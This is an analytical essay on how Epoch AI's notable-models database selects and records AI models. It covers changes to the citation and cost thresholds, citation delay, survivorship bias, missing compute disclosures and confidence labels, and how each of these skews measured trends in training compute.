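The table shows how the tests apply to four models that pass and to the paper *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, which Epoch AI rejects. DQN is DeepMind's game-playing system from the 2015 paper *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*.

| Model or paper | Tests passed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Citations, state of the art | Over 5,000 citations; advanced the state of the art in autonomous game-playing |
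| Llama 2-70B | Citations, cost, use, historical significance | 16,911 citations; estimated cost of $1.1 million |
| SNARC | Historical significance | One of the first neural learning systems |
| GraphCast | State of the art | Comparison with other forecasting models on a weather database |
| *Scaling scaling laws with board games* | None | Few citations, small models, no attempt at a record |

Llama 2-70B passes four tests but doesn't have the tag for state of the art. That tag requires a model to beat closed models as well as open ones, and in the paper's abstract, Meta reports only that its chat models beat other open-source chat models on most of the benchmarks it tried.

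Sevilla and colleagues cite the board-games paper in their introduction as one of several works that drew attention to the link between AI capabilities and scale. The paper was influential because of its analysis, and its models were just experimental material. Rejecting it makes sense if the database is meant to list important models. But if the paper had received 5,000 citations, its small models would have qualified, even though nobody would have been citing it for how well they played.

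### How the tests have changed

Epoch AI and the team behind the 2022 dataset have rewritten the tests several times.

| Test | 2022 | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 | Over 5,000 |
| Training cost | None | None | Over $1 million, or 1% of the most expensive model's cost if greater |
| Use | Deployment in a notable context | Significant use | Over one million monthly active users |
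| State of the art | Generally required; an important advance also made a model notable | Improvement on a recognised benchmark | Best existing model for a task of genuine interest |
| History | Historical importance | Historical relevance | Historical significance equivalent to the other tests |
| Judgement | Subjective selection for models from 2020 onwards | No separate test | Any model that staff consider at least as notable |

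Some of these changes affect which models qualify. A medical system that a few hundred specialists relied on might have counted as deployed in a notable context in 2022, but it could not reach the current threshold of a million monthly users. An influential neural network that lost to rival methods can now qualify through historical significance alone, though it would have had trouble meeting the 2022 requirement to advance the state of the art.

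The cost test seems to date from 2024. Epoch AI didn't include one in its guide for contributors, last edited in February of that year, but by October it was listing high training costs among the reasons for calling a model notable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, an April 2025 paper that forecasts how many models will exceed various compute thresholds, gives the cost test as a flat $1 million and the citation threshold as 1,000. It has no test for staff discretion. The rise to 5,000 citations, the 1% rule and the discretion test therefore probably came between April 2025 and June 2026.

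It is unclear exactly when Epoch AI changed the notability tests. Its public changelog has entries for June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, but none of them covers a change to the tests. Epoch AI may have revised them in July 2025, when it expanded the documentation, but this is a guess.

In July 2026, Epoch AI's main data page gave the threshold as 1,000 citations. It also had two different lists of tests, only one of which included cost. The page refers readers to the documentation for details, and the documentation uses 5,000 both in its list of tests and in its explanation of why DQN qualifies. The current threshold is therefore very likely 5,000.

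Old wording also still appears in research that uses the data. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, a November 2025 study of how scientists adopt AI models, used a snapshot of 2,100 models from Epoch AI. It describes selection by 1,000 citations and "subjective criteria for newer models", which is close to the 2022 version. This is only weak evidence that the threshold was still 1,000 in late 2025, because the description may come from older documentation.

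Epoch AI gives no reason for raising the citation threshold. The most likely reason is that researchers now publish far more AI papers, which means more citations overall, so 1,000 citations is less unusual than it once was. The 1% rule probably has a similar purpose, since training runs that cost $1 million have become fairly common.

It is also unclear whether staff removed the tag from older models with between 1,000 and 5,000 citations. The total number of notable models has risen since 2024, but staff were adding models throughout, so it could have risen either way. Anyone with the downloadable file could check by counting the models that have fewer than 5,000 citations and "highly cited" as their only tag. If there are many, the notable subset mixes two versions of the test.

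Raising the citation threshold and adding a cost test both shift the notable subset from cheap academic models towards expensive commercial ones. For example, a 2019 academic model with 3,000 citations and no other claim to notability would have passed in early 2024 but would fail now. A 2022 corporate model whose only claim is that it cost $3 million now passes if staff compare costs at release, though it would have failed in early 2024.

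The choice of tests affects counts by sector. Stanford HAI gives state-of-the-art advances, historical significance and high citation rates as examples of Epoch AI's criteria, and finds that industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025. A university model from 2025 had little time to collect 1,000 citations before Stanford's snapshot in February 2026. Few universities spend $1 million on a single training run or operate a service with a million users, so their models would mostly have to lead a benchmark or be judged notable by Epoch AI's staff. Industry's lead is surely real, but the tests probably exaggerate it. Counting only the models tagged as state of the art would give some idea of how much.

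### Fixed rules or judgement

The best argument for discretion is that models can become important in ways that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. GraphCast would have failed a strict benchmark rule, and a very cheap model could change how people use AI without setting a record. If Sevilla and colleagues had required 1,000 citations for every model in 2022, they would have left out many of the newest systems, which readers most wanted to know about.

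Fixed rules also go out of date. A $1 million threshold becomes less selective as spending rises, and someone eventually has to choose a new one. That choice also requires judgement, and it affects many models at once.

Other researchers can't repeat a selection that depends on what Epoch AI's staff found impressive. Anyone who applies a threshold of 5,000 citations to the same file will get the same list, but two people who look for models "at least as notable" probably won't, and the same person might choose differently after a few years.

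Judgement about which models are notable can also unintentionally bias the measured growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues warned that the models people regard as notable are more likely to be large and recent. They expected a higher proportion of such models to lengthen the measured doubling time. In their data, compute for the largest models doubled about every 10 months, compared with about every 6 months for the rest. In a period when the largest models were growing faster than the others, the same bias could shorten the measured doubling time.

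Staff have to decide which tasks are of genuine interest, which venues are reputable and how much influence counts as historical significance, so removing the discretion test would not make the selection fully repeatable. The citation test is the only one an outsider can repeat by looking up a single number. The cost test is the next easiest to repeat, but an outsider would need Epoch AI's estimate or enough information to make another.

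Discretion seems well worth having in a directory of important models, since leaving out an obviously important model would be worse than including a doubtful one. The case for it is weaker when measuring trends, mainly because analysts can't tell which models were included by discretion. Epoch AI could fix most of this with little effort by adding a sixth tag for discretionary choices and recording the date of every change to a threshold. Analysts could then compare growth rates fitted with and without the discretionary models.

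Until then, they can make a rougher check by defining their own subset, such as every model with over 5,000 citations or a cost above $1 million, and comparing its growth rate with that of the full notable list. Most entries have neither figure, which limits this check. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* takes the simpler approach of cautioning readers to allow for the selection effect when they interpret its forecast to 2028, which uses 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023.

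## Survivorship bias and the delay before a model qualifies

A model's chance of being in the notable subset also depends on its age. A system from the 1960s is in the database only if someone later thought it worth writing about, while a model from last year has had little time to be cited. Either effect can change a measured growth rate, but the citation delay is the bigger problem in studies of the past few years.

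### Forgotten systems before 2010

Epoch AI's database has 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years. The earlier models come mainly from textbooks and reviews, so this part of the database has survivorship bias, meaning that it lacks systems that failed or were forgotten. A textbook writer has good reason to cover the perceptron, but not a pattern-recognition program that a company abandoned in 1968. An unsuccessful model from 2023 may have left a preprint or a Hugging Face page for staff to find.

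Sevilla and colleagues fitted their trend for 1952 to 2010 to just 19 systems, about one every three years. The fitted line rises from about 3 × 10^4 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP and doubles every 21.3 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.0 to 29.3 months. Over 58 years, that interval corresponds to growth of between 14-million-fold and 2-trillion-fold. Adding seven more systems from just 2010 and 2011 shortens the doubling time to 19.6 months.

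They calculated the interval with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing random samples from their data and refitting the line. They also multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two. This procedure shows how much the answer depends on particular systems among the 19, but not how it would change with systems that were never in the dataset, so the real uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests.

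If most forgotten systems used little compute, and the oldest were forgotten most often, the early end of the trend line is too high and measured growth is too slow. Suppose the line is ten times too high in 1952 and correct by 2010, with the error shrinking steadily in between. Compute would then have risen by 10.8 orders of magnitude instead of 9.8, and the true doubling time would be 19.3 months. If the line were 100 times too high in 1952, the doubling time would be 17.7 months, which is still inside the published interval.

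Survivorship bias therefore has fairly little effect on this trend, because the period is so long. It also can't explain why growth sped up after 2010, when the doubling time fell to about 6 months. For growth before 2010 to have been that fast, the line's 1952 value would have to be about 25 orders of magnitude too high, which is impossible because that value is only 30,000 FLOP.

Adding more models would not necessarily make the pre-2010 estimate more accurate. Sevilla and colleagues expected a larger dataset to lengthen the doubling time slightly, because recent obscure papers are easier to find. If the compute trend line is already too high in the 1950s, its slope is too shallow, and adding systems that used little compute only from the 1990s and 2000s would make it shallower still.

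However, a few organisations in the 1960s may have used a lot of compute on systems that led nowhere and were forgotten. If so, leaving those systems out makes the early end of the trend too low and the measured growth too fast. Most of them would be outside deep learning, where Epoch AI's early coverage is thinnest. I would still guess that forgotten systems used less compute on average than the recorded ones, but nobody has a sample of them to check.

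Ten of the 19 systems used more compute than any earlier system in the dataset, partly because the data are so sparse. At the fitted rate, compute more than triples in three years, so the next recorded system often sets a record. Fitting the trend to only the record-setting systems makes little difference, giving a doubling time of 19.9 months. Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier found a doubling time of about two years for 1959 to 2012. Their result adds less support than it seems to, because they too had picked older results that people still remembered.

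### How long citations take

At a constant citation rate, the time a paper needs to pass the citation test is:

waiting time in years = citation threshold / citations per year

Suppose two papers each gain 1,000 citations a year, one starting in 2016 and the other in 2025. With a threshold of 5,000, the first paper's model qualifies in 2021 and the second's in 2030. In data downloaded in 2026, only the first model has the "highly cited" tag, although the papers differ only in age. With the old threshold of 1,000, the models would have qualified in 2017 and 2026, so the higher threshold makes the wait five times as long.

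The next table gives the citation rate that a paper needs in order to qualify by 2026.

| Citations start in | Years to collect them | Citations needed per year for 1,000 | Citations needed per year for 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| 2021 | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 2024 | 2 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 2025 | 1 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

*Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research on medicine, physics and chemistry in which citations to a paper peaked and then declined exponentially, with a faster decline for more recent papers. With a decline like that, a model that would otherwise qualify late may never qualify. If a paper gets 1,000 citations in its first year and a fifth fewer in each following year, its total stays below 1,000 / (1 − 0.8) = 5,000, so it would never meet a threshold of 5,000 citations.

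Several studies have measured how old the works are that machine-learning papers cite. Wahle and colleagues sampled papers published from 1980 to 2023 and found an average age of 9.6 years in machine learning. The average is much lower in recent papers. For AI fields on arXiv, it fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022, according to Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.)

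Cited works are even newer in some fast-moving subjects. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) covers reward modelling, which trains models to score the output of other AI systems. Works cited in 2025 reward-modelling papers were 3.6 years old on average, and 62% of citations in the subject's papers went to papers less than two years old.

These results suggest that a popular new paper can collect citations quickly, which would shorten the wait. But they may also mean that researchers stop citing papers sooner, which would make 5,000 citations harder to reach for papers that don't get most of their citations early. None of the three studies measured how long a paper takes to reach a given total. The average age of references also falls when a field publishes more papers each year, because there are more new papers to cite. Wahle and colleagues still found a decline after roughly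 correcting for this, while Nguyen and Eger attribute the trend to how quickly AI fields produce new knowledge.

The length of the delay for the models in Epoch AI's database is therefore unknown. Someone could measure it by finding the date on which each paper that now has more than 5,000 citations passed that number, but this would miss papers that will pass it later.

### How the delay could raise recent growth

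Until it gathers citations, a recent model must qualify mainly through its cost, its users or a state-of-the-art result. The cost test favours large models by design, and the other two often do as well. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes that a small model may have to wait for citations or users, while the largest models usually qualify at once. The main exceptions are cheap models that lead a specialised benchmark.

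An invented example shows how this delay could change a measured growth rate. Suppose developers release 20 important models a year. Ten are expensive to train and qualify immediately. The other ten use a hundredth as much compute and qualify only through citations. Compute for both groups grows 5x per year. By the end of 2026, all the low-compute models from 2021 have qualified, and the share falls by 20 percentage points with each later release year, reaching zero for 2026.

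| Release year | Cheap models that have qualified | Logarithmic average, compared with complete data |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 of 10 | correct |
| 2022 | 8 of 10 | 1.3x too high |
| 2023 | 6 of 10 | 1.8x too high |
| 2024 | 4 of 10 | 2.7x too high |
| 2025 | 2 of 10 | 4.6x too high |
| 2026 | 0 of 10 | 10x too high |

A straight line fitted to the logarithmic averages for 2021 to 2026 gives growth of 7.8x per year instead of 5x. A line fitted to 2010 to 2026 gives about 5.5x, because most of its points are correct. If the low-compute models used a tenth as much compute as the high-compute ones, instead of a hundredth, the estimate for 2021 to 2026 would be 6.3x.

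A tenfold error at one end of the data therefore distorts a short trend much more than a long one. It shortened the pre-2010 doubling time by only two months, because that period covers 58 years and almost ten orders of magnitude. Over six years, it can raise the yearly growth factor by more than half. An apparent acceleration in the last few years of the notable subset is therefore more suspect than the average growth rate since 2010.

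Missing compute estimates for the largest models could partly cancel this effect.

### Evidence that small models are waiting

The best evidence for a delay comes from model counts. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that the yearly number of notable models with compute estimates had fallen slightly since 2021. In a copy of the database from a year earlier, the fall began before 2021. A real decline would have started in the same year in both copies, but the start moved later because staff had filled in some of the missing models in the meantime.

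This is convincing evidence that recent years are incomplete, but it doesn't show that the missing models are small or that citations are why they are missing. Epoch AI thinks the decline is mostly due to incomplete coverage, and it also attributes the decline to frontier developers publishing fewer details. It says some of the decline may be real.

The assumption about delay strongly affects forecasts. In its middle scenario, Epoch AI extended the 18% annual growth in notable models since 2010, including the recent dip, which gave 162 models in 2030. In a higher scenario, it treated the whole dip as reporting delay and extended the 25% annual growth from 2010 to 2021, which gave 310 models, nearly twice as many.

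Some of Epoch AI's other figures suggest that the missing models are small ones. While the total was falling, the number of notable models within a factor of ten of the largest training run rose quickly between 2019 and 2024, so the largest models made up a growing share of the recent data. One would expect this if small models had not yet received enough citations to qualify, but also if more companies could afford very large training runs, which was certainly happening.

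Epoch AI also estimated that at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. Some of the other 168 may qualify later, but many never will, so this gap is better evidence of selection by size than of delay.

There is also some evidence against a large effect. If small models were missing mainly from recent years, the spread of training compute in those years should have narrowed. Epoch AI examined the distribution of compute below the largest training run in each year from 2010 to 2024 and found no clear trend in its shape. This is only modest evidence, because the shape varied a lot from year to year, which could hide a gradual change. The analysis also used the old threshold of 1,000 citations, and the delay before a model qualifies is longer now.

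The delay in recent counts has been measured, but its effect on the growth rate is still only plausible. An analyst could test it by fitting the growth rate over the same release years, say 2018 to 2023, in a copy of the database from early 2024 and one from late 2026. If small models are added late, the older copy should show faster growth. The analyst would need to apply the same citation threshold to both copies and use the newer compute estimates in both, so that corrections to old estimates don't affect the result.

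A simpler check needs only the current file. Epoch AI does not break down its total of 1,128 notable models by test and release year, but the file contains both fields. An analyst could calculate the share of each year's models that have "highly cited" as their only tag. If that share is high for 2016 and close to zero for 2025, the citation delay is changing the mix of models. Comparing the compute of models with only that tag with the rest would then show whether the change is large enough to matter.

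### Why the count for a past year can change

The database's makers have tried several ways to reduce the delay. For example, Sevilla and colleagues used their judgement to select systems from 2020 onwards. This avoided the wait for citations, but it meant that the selection method changed near the end of their 2010 to 2022 trend.

Epoch AI updates citation counts monthly, so staff can see when an older paper crosses the threshold, but it is less clear how quickly they then tag its model as notable. In October 2023 Epoch AI reviewed its notability tags to make sure it hadn't missed any systems, which suggests that staff were assigning tags by hand at the time. If so, a paper could have had enough citations for months before anyone tagged its model.

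Epoch AI also keeps adding older models under their original release dates, so the count for 2016 can rise in 2026. The count can also fall if staff apply a higher threshold to models that had already qualified. According to the early-2024 guide, the goal is to include "every system that has ever met the notability criteria", and Epoch AI was planning to add 1,000 more systems.

The total can change considerably within a year. An outside analyst's *Data Dictionary*, which documents a study of training compute and cost, lists 1,011 notable models in a file downloaded on 2 May 2026. Epoch AI's more recent total is 117 higher. Stanford HAI counted 80 notable models from the United States and China combined for all of 2025. Unless 2026 was an unusually productive year, new releases can't explain the whole increase, so some of the 117 are probably older models. Stanford HAI took its snapshot six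 weeks after the end of 2025, so its count for that year is likely to rise.

An analysis should therefore give the date its author downloaded the data. Epoch AI's suggested citation has a space for an access date. Without that date, the citation's entry for reference software gives only July 2025, even if the analyst used a file from 2026. The sample code on the same page loads the file from a fixed web address, so the same script can produce a different growth rate a year later.

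It also helps to record which file was used and its update date. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's four files had update dates ranging from 16 to 24 November, so two subsets downloaded on the same afternoon could differ by a week of changes. Saving the original file is safer than relying on the date alone, because Epoch AI's changelog doesn't record when the citation threshold rose. The *Data Dictionary* kept a copy of the raw file, so anyone with access to that copy can repeat the fit after Epoch AI changes the live data.

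## Commercial models with missing details

The cost and user tests raise companies' share of notable models, so industry is over-represented in the database's counts. It is under-represented in trends in training compute, because companies tend to publish the least about training and a model without a compute figure is left out of those trends. Such a model still adds to industry's count, but it doesn't affect the measured growth rate.

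### Industry's share of large models

Of the 81 large-scale models in their 2024 list, Rahman and colleagues attributed 71 to industry and only 2 to academia.

| Developer | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 71 | 88% |
| Industry and academia together | 6 | 7% |
| Academia | 2 | 2% |
| Government | 2 | 2% |

The only test for this list was training compute above 10^23 FLOP, so slow citations can't explain industry's lead here. The obvious explanation is cost. Rahman and colleagues estimate that a training run that size costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at late-2023 chip rental prices, and few university departments can spend that much on one model. Industry therefore does lead among expensive models, even if the notability tests exaggerate its share of important ones.

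Shares by sector also depend on how the database treats joint work. Epoch AI calls a model an industry-academia collaboration if at least 30% of its authors come from each sector. A paper with seven company and three university authors qualifies, but one with eight and two does not. The current categories separate collaborations that lean towards industry from those that lean towards academia, and they don't include government. Anyone comparing today's file with the 2024 figures would have to regroup some models first.

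### Why compute figures are missing

Only 38% of the models in the database have a compute figure, which leaves 2,302 without one. Many of these figures are probably missing for reasons other than company secrecy. Some of the models will be small academic ones whose authors didn't report enough detail, or recent additions that staff haven't yet worked through. Epoch AI doesn't publish a breakdown of the 38% by sector, but the downloadable file has the columns needed to calculate one.

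Both ways of estimating compute, from the hardware or from the model's size and training data, need information that developers often leave out. For the hardware method, Epoch AI knows the type of chip for 32% of models, the number of chips for 23% and the training time for 15%. It knows the share of the chips' peak speed used in training for only 63 models (2%). Staff can assume a typical value for that share, as they did for Llama 2-70B (40%), but the number of chips and the training time are much harder to guess. The other method requires the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so neither method works when a company publishes none of these details.

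Random gaps would make a growth rate less precise without pushing it up or down. But the rate could be biased if large companies become more secretive over time while everyone else publishes as before.

Suppose five large companies each train a model with 10^25 FLOP, five smaller developers each use 10^23, and all ten publish their figures. The next year every developer uses four times as much compute, but four of the large companies stop publishing. The geometric mean of the published figures then falls by 14% instead of quadrupling. If those four companies had published nothing in either year, the mean would have been too low in both years, but the growth rate would have been correct.

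Epoch AI says the number of notable models with compute estimates has fallen recently partly because frontier developers disclose less, so the example is plausible. The effect works against that of the citation delay, which can make growth look too fast, but nobody has measured how much the two offset each other.

### Which models tend to be missing

Rahman and colleagues gave examples of systems they couldn't assess properly in 2024. The missing information ranges from a single number to whether a model exists.

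| Kind of system | Examples | What outsiders lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Closed general-purpose models | Claude 3 | Training compute |
| Image and video generators | Sora, Runway's Gen-2, Midjourney | Details of the training data and hardware |
| Robotics | Nvidia's CALM | Details of custom, private datasets |
| Security and business software | Darktrace, McAfee, the chatbot service Dante | Most technical details |
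| Products that may use another company's model | Microsoft Azure's chatbots, Salesforce's Einstein GPT | Whether the seller had trained a model of its own |
| Unannounced models | Unknown | Whether the models exist |

A closed model such as Claude 3 has a name and a release date, so a database can give it a row with an empty compute field, and an analyst can count the empty fields. A security product may have no row. ByteDance's Tako, a chatbot inside TikTok, falls between these cases. Rahman and colleagues were almost certain that it didn't use GPT-4, which suggests that a different model existed, but they had no idea how much compute or data had gone into it. They also couldn't tell whether the makers of the image generator Craiyon had trained a large model or adapted an existing one, Stable Diffusion.

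Missing compute figures also distort comparisons between kinds of AI. Language models made up 85% of the 81 confirmed models, while models with unknown compute were more likely to generate images or video or to control robots. Some image and video generators may have been close to the largest models of the time, but their developers typically published no training details. An analyst who compared only the known figures could therefore underestimate how much compute companies used to train video models.

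Disclosure is also related to size. Developers had made 38 of the 81 models available for download, and 86% of those 38 used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. The largest, Falcon-180B, used 3.8 × 10^24, about a fifth as much as GPT-4. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, which is half of what the second estimation method needs. The known figures therefore come disproportionately from open models, which were mostly at the lower end of the large-scale range.

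Closed models aren't always left out, though. Staff had estimated the compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the two largest models on the 2024 list, even though both were closed. But Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no estimate, although Rahman and colleagues thought they were probably among the largest models trained up to then. Only a handful of models are at the frontier, so two omissions are a large share of them.

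### The list of unconfirmed models

Rahman and colleagues' remedy was a separate table of models that might have used more than 10^23 FLOP. They built it in four steps:

1. They took every model in the database from 2022 or later with unknown training compute.
2. They removed models with fewer than 3 billion parameters or fewer than 10 billion training data points.
3. They removed models that developers had made by fine-tuning another model.
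4. They looked at the rest by hand and removed those that had probably used less than 10^23 FLOP, judging by evidence such as the training hardware or what the model could do.

This left 86 models, slightly more than the 81 confirmed ones. The table therefore roughly doubles the number of candidates.

The size limits in the second step were based on models with known compute, and the usual formula suggests that they were conservative. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a language model with 3 billion parameters would need about 5.6 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, and a model trained on 10 billion tokens would need about 1.7 trillion parameters. Few models near either limit could have qualified in 2024. The parameter limit may be too strict for newer models if developers now train small models on much more data.

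Staff can remove fine-tuned models only if they know which ones are fine-tuned, and this list consists of models whose developers disclosed little. A company could fine-tune someone else's model and rename it, and the result could be listed as a large model the company trained from scratch. Some of the 86 models on the list may be there for that reason.

The manual check was deliberately lenient. Staff removed a model if it had probably fallen short of the threshold, but didn't need to show that the others had passed it. Rahman and colleagues accepted that some of the 86 may have used less than 10^23 FLOP. If the estimates for the other 81 models were right, staff had found between 81 and 167 large-scale models by April 2024.

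The unconfirmed list starts in 2022, so it leaves out earlier models whose developers kept their compute secret. Adding its 86 models to a chart of models per year would raise only the counts from 2022 onward and make growth in the number of large models look faster.

The list is most useful for comparing developers. Among confirmed models, the leading organisations were Google, Meta, DeepMind, Hugging Face and OpenAI. Including the unconfirmed models leaves the ranking broadly similar, but Anthropic and Alibaba move up. They ranked lower on the confirmed list partly because they had published little about their models, whereas Meta benefited from having released a dozen downloadable models at this scale. A ranking by confirmed models therefore reflects openness as well as output. The ranking also counts a joint model once for each organisation involved, so the sum of the organisations' totals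 would include some models more than once.

Industry's share can't change nearly as much. Even if all 86 unconfirmed models came from companies, the share would rise only from 88% to 94%. Missing compute data therefore has little effect on the claim that industry builds most large models, but it seriously weakens any claim about which company builds the most.

The table doesn't help estimate the growth rate, because unconfirmed models still have no compute figures and can't be plotted on the trend line. An analyst could assume a value for each, but the slope would then depend on those assumptions. The only complete solution is for developers to report their compute, as Rahman and colleagues asked them to do at the end of their article.

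### What the confidence labels mean

Many models fall between a published figure and a blank, because staff have made an estimate from incomplete evidence. Epoch AI labels these records by how far the true value could be from the recorded one, in either direction:

- "confident" means within a factor of 3;
- "likely" means within a factor of 10;
- "speculative" means within a factor of 30.

A speculative figure may come from benchmark scores, a leak, partial information about the hardware, or a vague statement by the developer, such as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points. For a model with 100 billion parameters, "trillions" of tokens could mean 2 trillion, which implies 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 20 trillion, which implies 1.2 × 10^25. Epoch AI marks speculative models with a small question mark on its interactive chart, but people can easily lose the mark when they copy the numbers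 into their own charts.

An error of this size could move a model such as Llama 2-70B across a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and labels the record "confident" because Meta published so much. If Meta had published less, staff could have reached the same estimate from weaker evidence. The last column converts each margin of error into months of growth at 4x per year.

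| Label | Possible range (FLOP) | Certain to exceed 10^23? | Error in months of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 2.7 × 10^23 to 2.4 × 10^24 | Yes | 10 |
| Likely | 8 × 10^22 to 8 × 10^24 | No | 20 |
| Speculative | 2.7 × 10^22 to 2.4 × 10^25 | No | 29 |

If the estimate is labeled "likely", the true figure could be 8 × 10^22, which is too low for the large-scale list. If it is labeled "speculative", the true figure could also be above 10^25, which would put the model on Epoch AI's list of the very largest models. The best estimate is the same in all three rows, so they would look identical in a spreadsheet that contains only that estimate.

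Errors like these tend to inflate counts above a high threshold, even when estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low. There are usually more models just below such a threshold than just above it, so more can be wrongly counted above it than below it. For example, if 100 models used 5 × 10^22 FLOP, 40 used 2 × 10^23, and one estimate in five put the model on the wrong side of 10^23, 20 models would be wrongly counted above the threshold and 8 wrongly counted below it. The count above the threshold would be 52 instead of 40.

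Random errors have less effect on a fitted growth rate, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out across a few hundred models. The errors don't cancel out if most estimates for one period are wrong in the same direction.

The confidence label covers training compute, parameters and dataset size, and describes whichever is most uncertain, so a record labeled "speculative" may still have an exact parameter count. Empty fields don't affect the label, so a record can be "confident" about its parameters and have no compute figure. Epoch AI fills in the confidence field for 3,535 models, and at least 2,106 of them have no compute figure. Anyone who wants reliable compute values needs to filter for both the label and a compute figure.

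### Anthropic's statement about Claude

Outsiders rarely learn whether their estimates for a closed model were right. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

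Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish repeated the point the same day, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He acknowledged that releasing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, which is also why the leading laboratories usually keep their compute secret. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. The figure is therefore comparable with Epoch AI's definition, which covers the main training run and later training.

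The statement is fairly credible. Being below 10^26 FLOP, a common threshold in proposals for regulating AI, could help a developer avoid regulation. But Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower the threshold to 10^25, which McCandlish expects to bring in more Claude models, and a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to recommend this. Anthropic does have some interest in appearing efficient, and McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

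Even informed outside estimates can be far off. Vladimir Nesov, a participant in the LessWrong discussion, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, on the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips using 8-bit arithmetic. After Kaplan's post, Nesov revised the guess to the equivalent of 25,000 chips using 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed. Half as many chips at half the speed perform a quarter of the operations, or about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

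The new figure is below 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's "confident" label allows for an error of up to a factor of three, so the lower limit for the old figure of 3 × 10^26 would have been exactly 10^26, which excludes the new figure. A "likely" label would have included it. Nesov's revision is still a guess, and so is the choice of models it applies to. Kaplan's "most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 FLOP.

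There are at least two reasons why outsiders might guess too high. One is that they infer compute from ability, assuming that models with similar scores needed similar amounts, which is wrong if one developer has better training methods. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of the evidence from Kaplan's post. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the main training run, but their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. The tests used different settings, so small differences mean little, but the results show that a higher score doesn't have to come from a larger main training run.

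The other reason is that a company's total spending is easier to find than the cost of one model. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training cost $490 million for 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $100 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's spending for the quarter. The rest could pay for serving customers, experiments and other training runs, so the total is of very little use for estimating the size of any one model.

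Kaplan's statement can't fill in many of the database's missing values, because it gives only an upper limit, and only for most of a year's models. Staff could use it to lower an estimate well above 10^26 if they were confident that the model wasn't one of the exceptions. For a model with no estimate, "less than 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25 or a tenth of that.

The effect of overestimates on measured growth depends on when they began. Suppose true growth is 4x per year and an analyst fits a line to the ten largest models of each year from 2021 to 2026. If the estimates for five of the 2026 models are four times too high and the rest are correct, the geometric mean for 2026 is twice what it should be and the measured growth rate is 4.4x per year. If outsiders had overestimated the same share of models by the same factor every year, the line would be too high but the growth rate would still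 be correct.

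## Developers outside the United States and the English-speaking world

Epoch AI's staff can miss a fully documented model if its developer published only in Korean or Chinese. The team behind the 2022 dataset acknowledged a bias towards English-language work but thought it "should not be too large of a problem". Two years later, searches in Chinese turned up many large models that were new to Epoch AI.

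### Searching in 15 other languages

For their 2024 list of large-scale models, Rahman and colleagues searched in 15 languages that are widely spoken or common in places with an active technology industry. These included Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Hebrew. In each language, the team entered the three to six most relevant AI keywords into the most popular search engine and looked at the top 100 results for each keyword, limited to 2020 onwards. This came to between 4,500 and 9,000 results in total.

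Chinese-language media was one of the best sources of models. The team translated terms such as "chatbot", "trillion parameter" and "large AI model" into Chinese with Google Translate, searched for them on Baidu and noted every AI model that came up. They then researched whether each one was large enough for the list. They also looked for models missing from the database on SuperCLUE and OpenCompass, two leaderboards that rank language models on Chinese-language benchmarks.

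Rahman and colleagues don't say how many of their 81 confirmed models came from these searches, so it is hard to tell how many an English-only search would have missed. The 2022 view may also have been fair at the time, because most of the models in question didn't exist yet. Developers released 63 of the 81 in 2022 or 2023, and China's share had grown in recent years.

The search could miss models because a machine-translated keyword may not be the term that local journalists use, and the top 100 results favour models with a lot of press coverage. Starting in 2020 excluded almost no large-scale models, since the only two before then were DeepMind's Go systems. But a small model from the 1980s documented only in Russian or Japanese would still be missing.

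Epoch AI planned to continue the search with an automated system that would search five of the 15 languages each month for news articles published since the previous search. The system would return to each language every three months, so Epoch AI hoped to find any model within three months of its release. Epoch AI now describes a weekly automated search through Google, and it is unclear whether that search still rotates through the languages. If it does, the newest models from non-English-speaking countries will tend to enter the database later than American ones, and a count by country made soon after the end of a year will favour the United States.

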